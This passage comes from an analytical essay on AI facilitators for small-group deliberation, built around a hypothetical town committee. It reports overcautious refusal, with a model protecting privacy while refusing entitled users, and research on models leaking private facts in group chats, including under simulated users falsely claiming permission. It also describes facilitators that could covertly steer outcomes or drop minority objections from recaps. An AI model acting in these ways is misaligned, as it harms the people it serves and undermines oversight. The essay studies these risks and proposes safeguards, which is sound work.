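Tomasz's request is harder to handle, because the AI facilitator now knows something it must keep out of everything it writes to the group. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs keep secrets in group chats. They gave seven models invented workplace conversations in which the model spoke for one member of a team of 20. The model's notes about that person mixed private facts, such as a health condition, with useful ones, such as a need for a lighter schedule. Each conversation ended with a work question, and a careless answer could reveal the private facts.

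GPT-5.5 revealed a secret in 49% of group conversations when the instructions did not name the people who should not learn it. When the instructions did name them, it still revealed the secret in 27% of group conversations, compared with 14% when only one person would see the answer. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the corresponding figures were 23% and 10%. Strict privacy instructions cut GPT-5.5's rate in group conversations from 49% to 9%, but the share of useful answers also fell, from 82% to 66%. The stronger models often leaked a secret even though they could answer separate questions about who should know it.

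These models spoke for one person, so the percentages don't apply directly to a facilitator, which may have more to keep track of. If each of the five members tells it one secret, every public message must keep each secret from the other four members, which makes 20 combinations of secret and person.

Leaks also become more likely over time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, simulated users tried to get confidential information, sometimes by falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. An AI facilitator that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol might protect Tomasz's message but also refuse to tell Ruth what the group had said about heating.

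A safer design would keep Tomasz's message away from the part of the system that writes to the group. One copy of the model could handle private messages and another the public chat, and the software would pass on only wording that Tomasz had approved. Yang and colleagues similarly favour permission checks outside the model over relying on instructions to the model. If Margaret then asked in the chat whether anyone had privately mentioned the library, the public copy would have nothing to reveal. But it also couldn't use what Tomasz said to choose a good moment to ask about alternatives.

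### What carries over from the professional codes

Human facilitators and mediators have long worked for several people at once, and their professional codes cover many of the same conflicts. The International Association of Facilitators' code of ethics counts both the group and whoever hired the facilitator as clients. It requires facilitators to be impartial about content and to discuss any conflict of interest before they take the job. The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, require mediators to withdraw if they can't stay impartial. After disclosing a conflict of interest, a mediator may normally continue only if all the parties agree. Mediators may not pass on what someone said in a private session without that person's consent.

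The confidentiality rule applies to an AI facilitator almost unchanged, and would settle what to do with Tomasz's message. Confidentiality is harder in one respect, because the software stores what a mediator might only remember. That record may also be bad for the discussion. The facilitators in Beacock and Saltz's study often relied on people letting go of earlier concerns, which might be more difficult if an AI could retrieve every old disagreement.

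Schwarz's definition of a facilitator, described in the first section, requires all the members to accept the person in that role, and this requirement also applies to an AI. If Ruth refused to work with an AI, the council would have to offer a human facilitator or let the committee run its own discussion. Telling Ruth to accept the AI or leave the committee would make her consent meaningless.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to apply to the company that built the AI facilitator and the council that hired it. The facilitator has no business or job at stake, but the company wants the council to renew its contract, and the council may want a particular answer. Both should declare these interests to the committee. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a company may violate the duty of loyalty if it gives an AI agent secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants. That argument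 concerns agents that act for a user, but a committee would have at least as much reason to object to secret instructions.

Asking an AI to promise impartiality is much less useful. A facilitator instructed to be neutral can still slant a recap, so the council would need to test it for steering, as an earlier section described. The duty to withdraw doesn't carry over to an AI at all. A human mediator can step down when she notices that she has started to dislike one of the parties, but an LLM can't be relied on to notice its own bias, and it has no professional reputation to lose by staying. It would also be unwise to expect an LLM to resist pressure from the council the way Maggie did in Parry's interviews, so somebody else needs the power to stop it.

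Some of a facilitator's work also depends on judgement that no code covers. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, a 2026 paper from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, gives the example of a participant who bursts into tears and needs time to recover. It describes this as relatively frequent in deliberation.

### Controls for the group

The committee could hold several controls over its AI facilitator. The rules for using them matter, because a majority could use most of them against a minority.

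| Control | Who could use it | What to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the instructions | All five at the start, and at least four to change them later | Three members rewriting the rules in their own favour |
| Set how often the AI speaks | A majority | Leaving no time for unpopular points |
| Mute it | Each member on their own screen, or a majority for everyone | Muting it to block an objection |
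| See a summary of private exchanges | Any member | Revealing who wrote what |
| Dismiss it | A majority | Having nobody ready to take over |

Suppose Margaret, Dev and Tomasz mute the AI facilitator just before it posts the objection Colin asked for. The mandate could let them delay the message but not delete it, so it would still appear once before the vote. Colin could also post the objection himself, which is a reason for the AI to send him a copy.

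The summary of private exchanges should focus on what the AI wrote. It might show that the AI sent nine private messages, seven inviting someone to speak and two asking for clarification. If the AI had spent a week giving Ruth arguments against the centre, the summary would show that. The summary should leave out members' own messages and give only totals, to make it harder to tell who has been writing to the AI.

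Showing members more information can also influence them. The facilitators whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed wanted live displays of a discussion's themes and disagreements for themselves, but warned that showing them to participants could bias reactions, steer the outcome or deepen tensions. They still thought participants should be able to endorse or challenge the AI's summaries. The committee might therefore review summaries at agreed points instead of seeing a live display of its disagreements all week.

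Participants in the city task and in the Korean study of seniors and juniors complained about the AI's timing, which the researchers had set. Letting participants control how often it spoke might have helped. DemocracyNext describes an online platform from Stanford University that gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and cuts them off when it runs out. People who are less practised at speaking may need longer, and one facilitator warned that the rule could make some participants anxious enough to withdraw. If the group could change the rule, it would not have to accept the developer's idea of fairness.

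### How much power the council hands over

Controlling the AI facilitator won't help the committee much if the council can ignore its decision. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an authority transfers to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars and intended it mainly for decisions about AI by companies, governments and regulators. It can also describe a town council:

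| Level | What the council keeps | What the public process does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | All decisions | Has no formal role |
| L1 | The decision, and the choice of when and what to ask | Gives advice, which the council interprets |
| L2 | A power to amend or veto, under a procedure or criteria it set beforehand | Writes a complete decision that otherwise takes effect |
| L3 | The choice of when to start a process and on what question | Makes a binding decision, provided it is feasible |
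| L4 | Control over which events trigger a process, such as any building project above £1 million | Makes a binding decision whenever such an event occurs |
| L5 | No control within the area it has handed over | Also decides when and how to hold such processes, under checks and balances |

A higher level gives a body more power but doesn't mean its process is better. Ovadya and colleagues place the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, because Meta has agreed in advance to follow them, and the board's broader policy opinions at L1. But the board's designers did not set out to make it representative of the public. Binding a council to a badly informed or unrepresentative committee could be worse than letting the committee only advise. The council chose the five members itself, so townspeople could fairly object to giving them L3 powers.

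The levels can differ between decisions, even within the same organisation. The council could treat the vote on the centre as advice (L1) and still let the committee make binding decisions about the AI facilitator's instructions (L3). The reverse would be worrying, because a council that could rewrite the instructions whenever it liked might still be able to influence the result of a binding vote.

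Ovadya and colleagues provide a "democratic system card" for judging whether a process deserves its level. The card covers 13 features in three areas. Process quality includes whether participants are representative and well informed, and how well the process withstands manipulation. Delegation covers whether the authority has committed to the result and can bind itself to it. Trust covers conditions outside the process, such as public awareness and independent watchdogs. A full card ends with a judgement about the highest level at which the system could safely operate.

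Their example card for the Habermas Machine is incomplete. It describes the machine and its process quality, but leaves out delegation, trust and the final judgement. This is reasonable for a research project, since no authority had promised to act on its statements. The card records several weaknesses:

- The machine doesn't ensure that participants represent the population, and people without devices or a good connection may be unable to take part.
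- It gives participants no background information and relies on what they already know.
- The group statements aren't ready for anyone to implement.
- The designers haven't fully tested how well it withstands manipulation, including by people who exaggerate their opinions.
- Outsiders can understand the steps but can't easily check why the machine chose particular words.

The card also says that human oversight is important, but it doesn't say who should provide it or what they could do. The card isn't an independent assessment, because Michiel Bakker, who helped build the machine, is one of the paper's authors. People can describe their own system honestly and still miss problems that an outsider would find. Ovadya and colleagues also provide templates that an LLM can initially fill in. A council that received a card made this way should ask for the test results behind each answer.

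### Keeping the ability to deliberate

Even a well-tested AI facilitator that the committee fully controlled might do harm over time if people stopped learning to run discussions themselves. DemocracyNext argues that citizens' assemblies are valuable partly because they exercise seven "deliberative muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. People may get worse at these skills if they rely on software instead of practicing them.

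The paper borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. Complementary tools leave people with a skill even when the tool is gone, as an abacus does for people who learn mental arithmetic by training on it, while competitive tools weaken the skill. On this view, participants lose almost no skill to automatic translation and transcription. A first summary does some of their thinking for them, but may be worthwhile if they then question and revise it. In Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages. Each participant received an AI summary in their own language, which a facilitator had checked, as a starting point for further discussion.

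DemocracyNext is much more critical of AI that takes over facilitation or works out what the group thinks. Some practitioners noticed that groups lost energy when an AI sorted their ideas for them. DemocracyNext also shares Palomo Hernández's objection that people who use the Habermas Machine never deal with one another.

Most of this is still a prediction because, as DemocracyNext acknowledges, few of these tools have been tested by taking them away. It cites an experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with maths and reading performed worse once the help stopped, but a group's ability to listen and share speaking time may not work the same way. Human facilitators could have the same effect as an AI if they did everything for the group, so DemocracyNext recommends that any facilitator gradually step back as participants learn to manage on their own. To test the prediction,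 researchers could give some groups an AI facilitator for three meetings and others none, then have all the groups hold a fourth meeting without one.

*Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, published by the think tank Demos in January 2026, describes the first stages of a trial in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed social care. Organisers then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough's population and held three online sessions. A trained facilitator led part of the discussion. In other parts, small groups ran themselves, and the software nudged people who had not spoken.

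The groups struggled at first, and some sat in silence. They improved with practice and began bringing in ideas from earlier tables. Across the sessions, 83% to 93% of participants agreed they had opportunities to share their views in the self-run discussions. But one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word" and seemed nervous. Several people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long, which Demos says would be rare with a trained facilitator.

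If all 41 answered, 83% means that about seven people did not agree that they had opportunities to speak. The account gives no such percentage for the facilitated discussions, so the two methods can't be compared on this measure. The nudges were also far simpler than an AI facilitator that summarises and raises counterpoints. Demos helped to run the trial, and the account's author, who facilitated some of the sessions, admits to having been sceptical about groups without a human facilitator. Demos concludes that "the jury's still out". The improvement with practice is encouraging for DemocracyNext's idea of a facilitator who steps back, but some participants' nervousness suggests that someone should stay close enough to help.

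### Should outside standards be compulsory?

The council could ask the developer to prove that its AI facilitator is fair, but it would have trouble judging the evidence. Weinberg finds no established international standard or certification scheme for AI tools in democratic deliberation, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, data control and the protection of minority views. A tool would have to meet these requirements before any public body used it.

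Existing guidance only partly addresses whom an AI facilitator serves and who oversees it. The OECD's 2021 guidelines for evaluating deliberative processes cover how organisers designed the process, how participants experienced it and what influence it had, but they predate LLM facilitators. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits the states that join it to measures protecting people's ability to form opinions freely and take part in public debate, but it doesn't specify how well an AI's recap must represent a participant's views.

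Weinberg's most specific proposal is for independent testers to check whether an AI tool preserves dissenting and uncommon views about as well as people do when they summarise the same material without AI. A tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. He also proposes that organisers return AI summaries to participants for correction before any decision-maker sees them, and that public bodies renew contracts only after a serious audit.

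Someone would have to decide what "about as well" means. Suppose testers give human summarisers 50 minority views and an AI tool another 50. The people keep 40 and the AI keeps 35, a gap of ten percentage points. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI being 27 points worse than people to 7 points better. If the standard allowed a gap of no more than five points, testers would need to give the people and the AI about 1,000 views each to have a good chance of passing a tool that was as good as people. Whoever set the standard would also have to specify whether the people were professional summarisers or volunteers, since a weak comparison group would make the AI look better.

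Tests on this scale are expensive, but one set could serve many towns. If certification cost £100,000 and 500 consultations used the tool, certification would add £200 to the price of each consultation. A small developer with five customers would have to charge each one an extra £20,000 and might give up. Compulsory certification could therefore strengthen the large companies whose control over these tools already worries Weinberg. Public funding for tests of small and open-source systems would reduce this risk. Weinberg calls the necessary investment modest compared with what governments spend on AI development, but gives no estimate.

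Standards could also lock in early designs. A rule requiring equal speaking time would be easy to check, but some facilitators already consider that feature harmful. A certificate for one model might mean little after the developer replaced it, but repeating every test after each small update would discourage improvements. It would be better to regulate what participants are entitled to and what results a tool must achieve, and let developers choose how to meet those requirements. Each update could require a short set of tests, and a change of model could require the full set. The standard itself could have an expiry date.

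The requirements could also depend on how much power the process has. For an L1 consultation on park benches, a published system card, a human contact and a right to correct the summary might be enough. For a binding decision, or one about people's homes or benefits, independent tests of whether the AI represents minority views fairly and whether it steers the group should be compulsory, because those who lose out can't choose another service. Private messages need protection at every level.

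## Whether people and an AI can judge together

Suppose the committee's published statement begins "We believe the town should build a community centre." The five members discussed the question, but an AI facilitator summarised their arguments, chose which points to follow up and wrote the sentence. The townspeople could reasonably ask whether "we" means the five members, the members and the AI, or the committee as a body with views of its own.

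Philosophers distinguish shared agency from group agency. Shared agency means that two or more agents intend and do something together, rather than just acting side by side. Group agency is more demanding, because the group itself has to be an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of workers on strike, who act together although the agents are still the individual workers. A firm, a court or a state, by contrast, can be an agent in its own right. The committee's members could therefore share agency without the committee being an agent, and an AI might be able to take part in one kind of agency but not the other.

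### Bratman: plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared agency out of what individuals intend. As Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the view, people act together when their individual plans interlock, and Bratman doesn't posit a group mind. For the committee, his conditions come to roughly this:

- Each member intends that the five of them reach a recommendation.
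- Each intends that they get there partly because the others intend it too, and through plans that fit together. If Margaret plans to vote on Friday and Colin plans to bring new figures on Saturday, they have to be willing to adjust.
- All of this is out in the open among them.

The members don't have to agree about the centre, or even have the same reasons for taking part. Margaret may want a quick yes and Colin may want a well-documented no, but they can still share the intention to decide together.

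An AI facilitator behaves as if it met some of these conditions, since it works towards a recommendation and adjusts to what the members do. But for Bratman an intention is a settled part of a plan, which guides later choices and isn't lightly reconsidered. The committee's AI keeps to the month-end deadline because the deadline is in its instructions. If the council deleted that line, the AI would stop keeping to the deadline. One could reply that employees also get their plans from somebody else, and that an AI agent with a long-term memory could keep and revise plans. So an AI might meet the condition one day. But a facilitator like the one Córdova and colleagues built, which rereads the chat and scores three possible interventions, seems far from meeting it.

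The openness condition is useful even if an AI intends nothing. If the council had secretly told the facilitator to push for agreement, the five members would be carrying out a plan they didn't know about. They might still share the intention to decide, but not the intention to decide under pressure to agree.

### Gilbert: a commitment to one another

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, argues that people who act together have made a joint commitment. Fourie says this commitment creates a "plural subject" distinct from the individuals who enter it. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others. Once everyone has, nobody can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the others to do their part. If Colin stops replying on the day of the vote, the others are entitled to complain, even if his vote wouldn't have changed the result. Bratman also thinks that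 people who act together usually have such obligations, but he explains them by ordinary moral principles and doesn't include them in his definition of a shared intention.

Gilbert's conditions are the hardest for an AI to meet. The facilitator can write "I'm ready to help you decide", but if it went silent before the vote, Ruth would complain to the council or the software company, because they had promised her a working facilitator. She could scold the AI, but it is hard to see what it would owe her. It can remind Colin of his commitment on the others' behalf, but it has no claim of its own to waive if he wants to be released.

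Her account does explain how a sentence written by an AI could become the committee's. She holds that people can jointly commit to a view as a body even when some of them don't personally believe it. If the five members read the draft and openly adopt it, for example by ratifying it, each can hold the others to it, whoever wrote it. The members can't do this if the council publishes a draft that nobody has read.

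### List and Pettit: the group as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit ask what a group can do, rather than what its members intend or owe. In his 2021 paper, List says an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. He thinks we have good reason to call an organised group an agent when we can't explain its behaviour without doing so. Economists treat firms as agents, and scholars of international relations treat countries the same way. A group can be an agent even if its members disagree bitterly about what it should do.

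The committee barely qualifies, because it exists for two weeks to answer one question and anyone can explain what it does by describing five people. The council is a better candidate because it has budgets, staff and positions that outlast its members. Such a body has to keep its judgements consistent over time. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide.

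An AI facilitator could help with this by reminding the party in September of what it decided in January. The AI would then be part of what makes the party an agent. That alone wouldn't make it a member, since rules of procedure play a similar role and nobody counts them as members. List and Pettit's conditions apply to the group as a whole, so they allow an AI to play this role but don't determine what else it is.

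### Two majorities that don't add up

It is hard for a group to be consistent, even if every member is. Suppose the members agree that the town should build the centre only if it is both needed and affordable. Two weeks later, Dev's youth club has found another room, so he no longer thinks the centre is needed. Tomasz now thinks the old library would do. Ruth and Colin now accept that the town needs a centre but don't think it can pay for one.

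| | Needed? | Affordable? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
| Colin | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
| Tomasz | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (3–2) | Yes (3–2) | No (4–1) |

Every row is consistent except the last. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. The conflict is even starker in another of List and Pettit's examples, where three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All three oppose the trade, although majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they could bear the loss of pay.

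The committee can vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, in which case it recommends building, or it can vote only on the conclusion, in which case it recommends against. The AI facilitator might write, "Before you vote, can we check whether you think the centre is needed, and whether the town can afford it?" After the replies, it could add that a majority had said yes to both and offer to draft a recommendation in favour. Or it could just ask who wants to build. Both messages are polite and neutral in tone, and neither contains an argument. But the facilitator, which has no vote, decides the committee's judgement by choosing between them.

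A cleverer voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, give all members equal weight, apply the same rule to every proposition and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. Suppose that in a different committee of five, two members think the centre is both needed and affordable, one thinks it is needed but not affordable, one thinks it is affordable but not needed, and one thinks it is neither. The claims "needed", "affordable" and "not both" then have three supporters each. A procedure that treats all members and all propositions alike can go only by the number of supporters, so it must give the same answer on all three claims. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. The group also contradicts itself if the procedure rejects them all, because it then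 holds that the centre is neither needed nor affordable and also that it is both.

The group cannot keep every majority judgment and stay consistent. If it votes on the premises, it ignores what its members think of the conclusion. It could instead keep the majority's "no" on the conclusion and overrule the majority on a premise, which List and Pettit point out is just as consistent. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List asks which procedure is more likely to get the facts right. The answer varies, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose both premises are matters of fact and each member, judging independently, is right about each one 70% of the time. A majority of five is then right about a given premise 84% of the time.

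| If the centre really is... | Right answer | Correct when voting on premises | Correct when voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and affordable | Build | 70% | 48% |
| Needed but not affordable | Don't build | 86% | 93% |

So a committee should vote on the premises if it worries most about missing a good project, and on the conclusion if it worries most about wasting money. Voting on premises also tempts people to misreport their views. If Ruth, who thinks the centre is needed, said it wasn't, only two members would still say it was, and she would get the "no" she wants.

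The committee should make this choice in the facilitator's mandate, before anyone knows how the votes will fall. If it didn't, the facilitator could at least report the clash. It could say, "Three of you think it's needed, three think it's affordable, and only one thinks it's both," and leave the members to discuss and resolve the matter.

### Reasons that nobody chose

Members can also agree on a conclusion without agreeing on any reason for it. List imagines legislators who unanimously want to protect a natural habitat. Some care about its beauty, others about its rare species, its religious importance or the tourists it attracts. When they try to state why, a majority rejects each proposed wording.

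He describes two extreme views of what such a group should do. On the "minimal liberal" view, it should decide only what to do and leave the reasons private, because people may never agree on reasons and may find one another's reasons offensive. On the "comprehensive deliberative" view, it should also decide its reasons together, so that it can justify its actions when someone challenges them. Most political theorists hold a view between these two.

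An LLM can hide this disagreement. If the council asks it for a recommendation with a paragraph of reasons, it will probably write a fluent paragraph even if the members share no reasons. The townspeople would then read that the committee chose the centre "to strengthen community life", when one member wanted a room for teenagers, another wanted a polling station, and nobody had mentioned community life. The AI might have supplied the reasons for a recommendation the committee reached itself. It would be more honest to print the recommendation alone, or to list each reason with the number of members who hold it.

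### Tool, member or collaborator

People who agree about all of this may still disagree about what the AI facilitator is.

Some would call the AI facilitator a tool and the judgement wholly human. List allows that less autonomous AI systems may be best seen as advanced tools, and a facilitator that can only post messages in one chat could well be one. Fourie cites Barandiaran and Almendros, who conclude that current LLMs are not agents at all. They hold that an agent must maintain itself as an individual, have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Fourie also describes an objection by the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argues that only individuals with conscious minds literally have intentions, and that we speak only "as if" groups had them. If he is right, the committee has no judgement of its own even without an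 AI, and "we believe" is shorthand for what five people believe.

The facilitator can decide the outcome, as the two polls show, but that alone doesn't make it an agent. A voting rule can also decide the outcome. In an earlier example, the Schulze method and the Borda count picked different drafts from the same rankings, and nobody considers a voting rule a member of the committee.

Others think that people and AI systems can belong to one group agent. List's 2021 paper is mainly about the parallel between groups and AI systems, but it provides a starting point for this view. List argues that biological, electronic and social "hardware" can all support agency, so a group agent is in effect an AI that runs on people. He also expects new technologies to blur the boundaries between the three. If agency doesn't depend on what the parts are made of, it is hard to see why every part of a group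 agent has to be human.

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects organisations such as Boeing to use AI agents as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and argues that the resulting mixed group could be an agent. He argues against the view that the human employees form a group agent by themselves and merely use the AI, comparing them to a company's left-handed employees. The left-handed employees have no goals or actions as a group because nothing coordinates them separately from the rest of the company, and they would not become a group agent if AI agents replaced all the right-handed employees.

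This is a good argument, but it doesn't apply to the committee. If the council switched off the AI facilitator, the five members could still talk, vote and write a statement. The argument applies better to people who deal with one another only through an AI. The participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never communicated directly, so without the machine they would have had no group statement and would hardly have been a group. Whether the AI looks like a member may depend less on how intelligent it is than on whether the people could carry on without it.

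On a third view, the collaborator view, people and the AI collaborate, but only the people share intentions. This view fits the fact that an AI facilitator responds to what people say and they respond to it, which makes "tool" sound wrong in a way it doesn't for a hammer or a voting rule. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2023) lists four things that make a conversation partner seem like an agent: stating preferences, giving reasons for them, sticking to them under pressure, and changing them or compromising. A devil's advocate does at least the first two. None of the four requires the AI to be party to a commitment, so the collaborator view can accept most of what Gilbert says about people.

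This last view seems the most accurate for the committee, with one qualification. A facilitator that keeps to a neutral mandate has no preference about the centre to state, defend or give up, so by Sharma and colleagues' measure it would be a weak agent by design. Arguing more would make it more of a collaborator but less of a facilitator.

### Testing whether a group behaves like one agent

These positions rest partly on what an AI is like inside, which is hard to check. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour. Under this test, a group counts as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with one goal predicts what it does, including when something changes.

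They put this in terms of two causal models. A detailed model contains every individual, with their preferences and choices, and a simple model replaces the individuals with a single agent. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for any relevant intervention, changing the individuals and then summarising the result gives the same answer as translating the change into the simple model and running that. The simple model's agent must also change its behaviour in some circumstances. Otherwise anything would qualify as an agent, even a stone, which could be described as indifferent to everything.

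A system can have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The critic's goal is to predict the reward accurately, and the actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic. Neither aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

They then compared voting systems in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's satisfaction is

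U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the total for all five. The first term is the benefit of polluting, the second makes that benefit tail off, and the third is the harm from everybody's pollution. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The simple model gives each country one formula of the same shape, with its own A, B and D, so that its best choice is

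q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the countries' preferences. If a country behaves like one agent, the simple model should predict its new level of pollution. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay the same.

| How each country decides | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
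|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay the cost their report imposes on others. Countries that used this system or took the median vote were easy to predict as single agents, but countries that let a random citizen decide were not. The citizens were the same kind of people in all three cases, so the procedure makes a large difference to whether their country looks like an agent.

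This is a proof of concept with simulated voters and convenient formulas. The researchers also assumed that their interventions changed only one part of a country's preferences, which they knew to be true only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. But researchers could try something similar with real groups by giving many committees different running costs or mixes of members, with and without an AI facilitator, and seeing whether one set of group preferences predicts the decisions.

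A good score can show that a group behaves as a single agent, but not that its members are in charge. The random system did badly because the dictator kept changing. A permanent dictator, which the researchers didn't test, should be very easy to predict, because the country would have that person's preferences. In the same way, an AI facilitator that led every committee to the answer it favoured would make them all look like excellent agents, even though they were following the AI's preferences.

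### When the people aren't there

On Habermolt, a public website, people may not know about the discussion held on their behalf, whereas every account so far assumes that they take part. Each user has an AI delegate that interviews them and keeps a written memory of their views. The delegate regularly checks for new deliberations, joins those it judges it can handle, writes an opinion and ranks the possible group statements. Delegates can also write statements of their own, and the Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. The software places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the delegates update them.

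*Habermolt* examined 140 deliberations with 159 AI delegates and found signs that the delegates' opinions came partly from the underlying model. Similarity between opinions in the same deliberation, where 1 is the closest possible match, averaged 0.745 for opinions that delegates wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 delegates began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Delegates with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

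Users can correct anything their delegate has written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site's own system had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. Correcting a delegate's memory does not change the opinions it has already submitted in other deliberations.

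It is also unclear whether the winning statements represent anybody. The researchers asked two LLM judges to compare statements using each delegate's profile and opinion, so the scores measure how well a statement fits the delegates' records. No user rated the statements. The judges sometimes disagreed sharply. One preferred statements by an LLM told to be specific over ordinary LLM summaries in 26% of the comparisons that counted, and the other did in 87%. The paper's claim that delegates "do not recognise it as theirs" therefore depends on one judge.

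Suppose that while Colin is on holiday, Ruth proposes a centre paid for by grants, and his delegate accepts because he had objected only to taxes. The delegate may have guessed his view correctly, but Colin hasn't judged the proposal, because he has never heard of it. On Bratman's account, he can't share an intention to adopt it. On Gilbert's, he hasn't expressed readiness to commit to it, though he might have agreed in advance to accept whatever the delegate decides. List and Pettit's conditions are easier to satisfy, since a set of delegates could produce consistent positions for years and an organisation could act on them. If all five members sent delegates, the committee might keep functioning smoothly even though none of them knew what positions it held.

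Authorising someone to decide for you is respectable, and people do it when they elect a representative. But the result is a judgement made on the members' behalf, and a council that publishes it should say so rather than write "we discussed".

### What makes a judgement the group's own

The committee's judgement can be its own even though it didn't write its statement and may not have thought of every argument in it. People often adopt ideas from briefing papers and from one another. Whether the judgement is the committee's own seems to depend on what the members could do with the AI's contributions.

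People who judge together with an AI need access to the reasons, including the source of any figures the AI cites. They should also know which procedure produced the result, since "the committee supports the centre" means something different if four of the five members voted against it.

Participants also need a real chance to reject what the AI offers. A vote on the draft gives them that chance only if they have time to read it and can accept the consequences of rejecting it. If the draft arrives an hour before the deadline and the council will otherwise decide alone, five votes in favour may show only that the participants preferred a poor statement to none. Habermolt users have the right to reject almost everything, but they rarely use it.

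Control of the agenda is the easiest of these to lose without noticing. Even if the members have all the reasons and a free vote, the facilitator could determine the result by splitting the question into need and affordability. The members don't have to plan every step, but they should be able to ask for a different question, add an option such as the library, and go back to an earlier question. They keep more control if an AI facilitator tells them when the order or form of the questions would change the answer than if it quietly picks a sensible order.

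Whether a judgement is the members' own is a different question from whether they feel it is, and there is less evidence about the feeling than one might expect. Participants in the charity experiments reported whether they felt heard, but a person can feel heard and still think of the result as somebody else's.

Sharma and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a study that didn't involve AI. They hired 33 interior designers to work in pairs to choose a chair for a room, and collected 83 conversations. Afterwards, the designers said which parts of the design they had influenced and which they liked least. They reported having little influence over 42.7% of the parts they were unhappy with, and a lot of influence over 26.3%. This fits the idea that people are less content with results they didn't shape. But because the designers reported their own influence, some may have understated it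 for the parts they disliked. Being satisfied with part of a chair is also very different from supporting a public decision.

A better experiment would give groups the same final statement and tell them truthfully how it was produced. In some groups a member would have drafted it from the discussion, and in others an AI facilitator would have. Some groups would choose the questions they voted on, and others would get them from the facilitator. A week later, the researchers could ask each person to explain the decision to someone who disagreed with it. People who say "we decided" and can give the reasons have probably made the judgement their own, while those who say it but can't give the reasons feel an ownership they no longer have.

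## Who answers for the group's judgement

Suppose the committee recommends the community centre and the council builds it. Two years later the centre closes because the town can't afford to heat it. Ruth had warned in the chat about heating bills, but the AI facilitator left her warning out of its recaps and the statement all five members ratified. The members say they relied on the AI. The council says it followed the members, and the developer says the council configured the system.

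Answering for a judgement can mean explaining it, taking the blame for it, paying for the damage or making sure it doesn't happen again. The same people don't have to do all of these. The council may owe the town an explanation even if it did nothing wrong, and the members may deserve some blame without owing anyone money.

### The responsibility gap

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that AI agents might open "responsibility gaps", with nobody to hold accountable for a harmful action. The argument starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The members didn't control what the AI put in its recaps. The council gave it neutral instructions and couldn't have known that a message about heating would disappear. The developer never saw the chat. The AI did leave the message out,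 but it can't feel guilty, pay compensation or lose an election.

One reply is that people can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. Suppose tests show that the AI's recaps omit one in six objections from people in the minority. If a discussion contains five such objections and the omissions are independent, the chance that the recap omits at least one is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. The council couldn't have predicted that the recap would omit Ruth's warning in particular, but it should have expected it to omit at least one objection.

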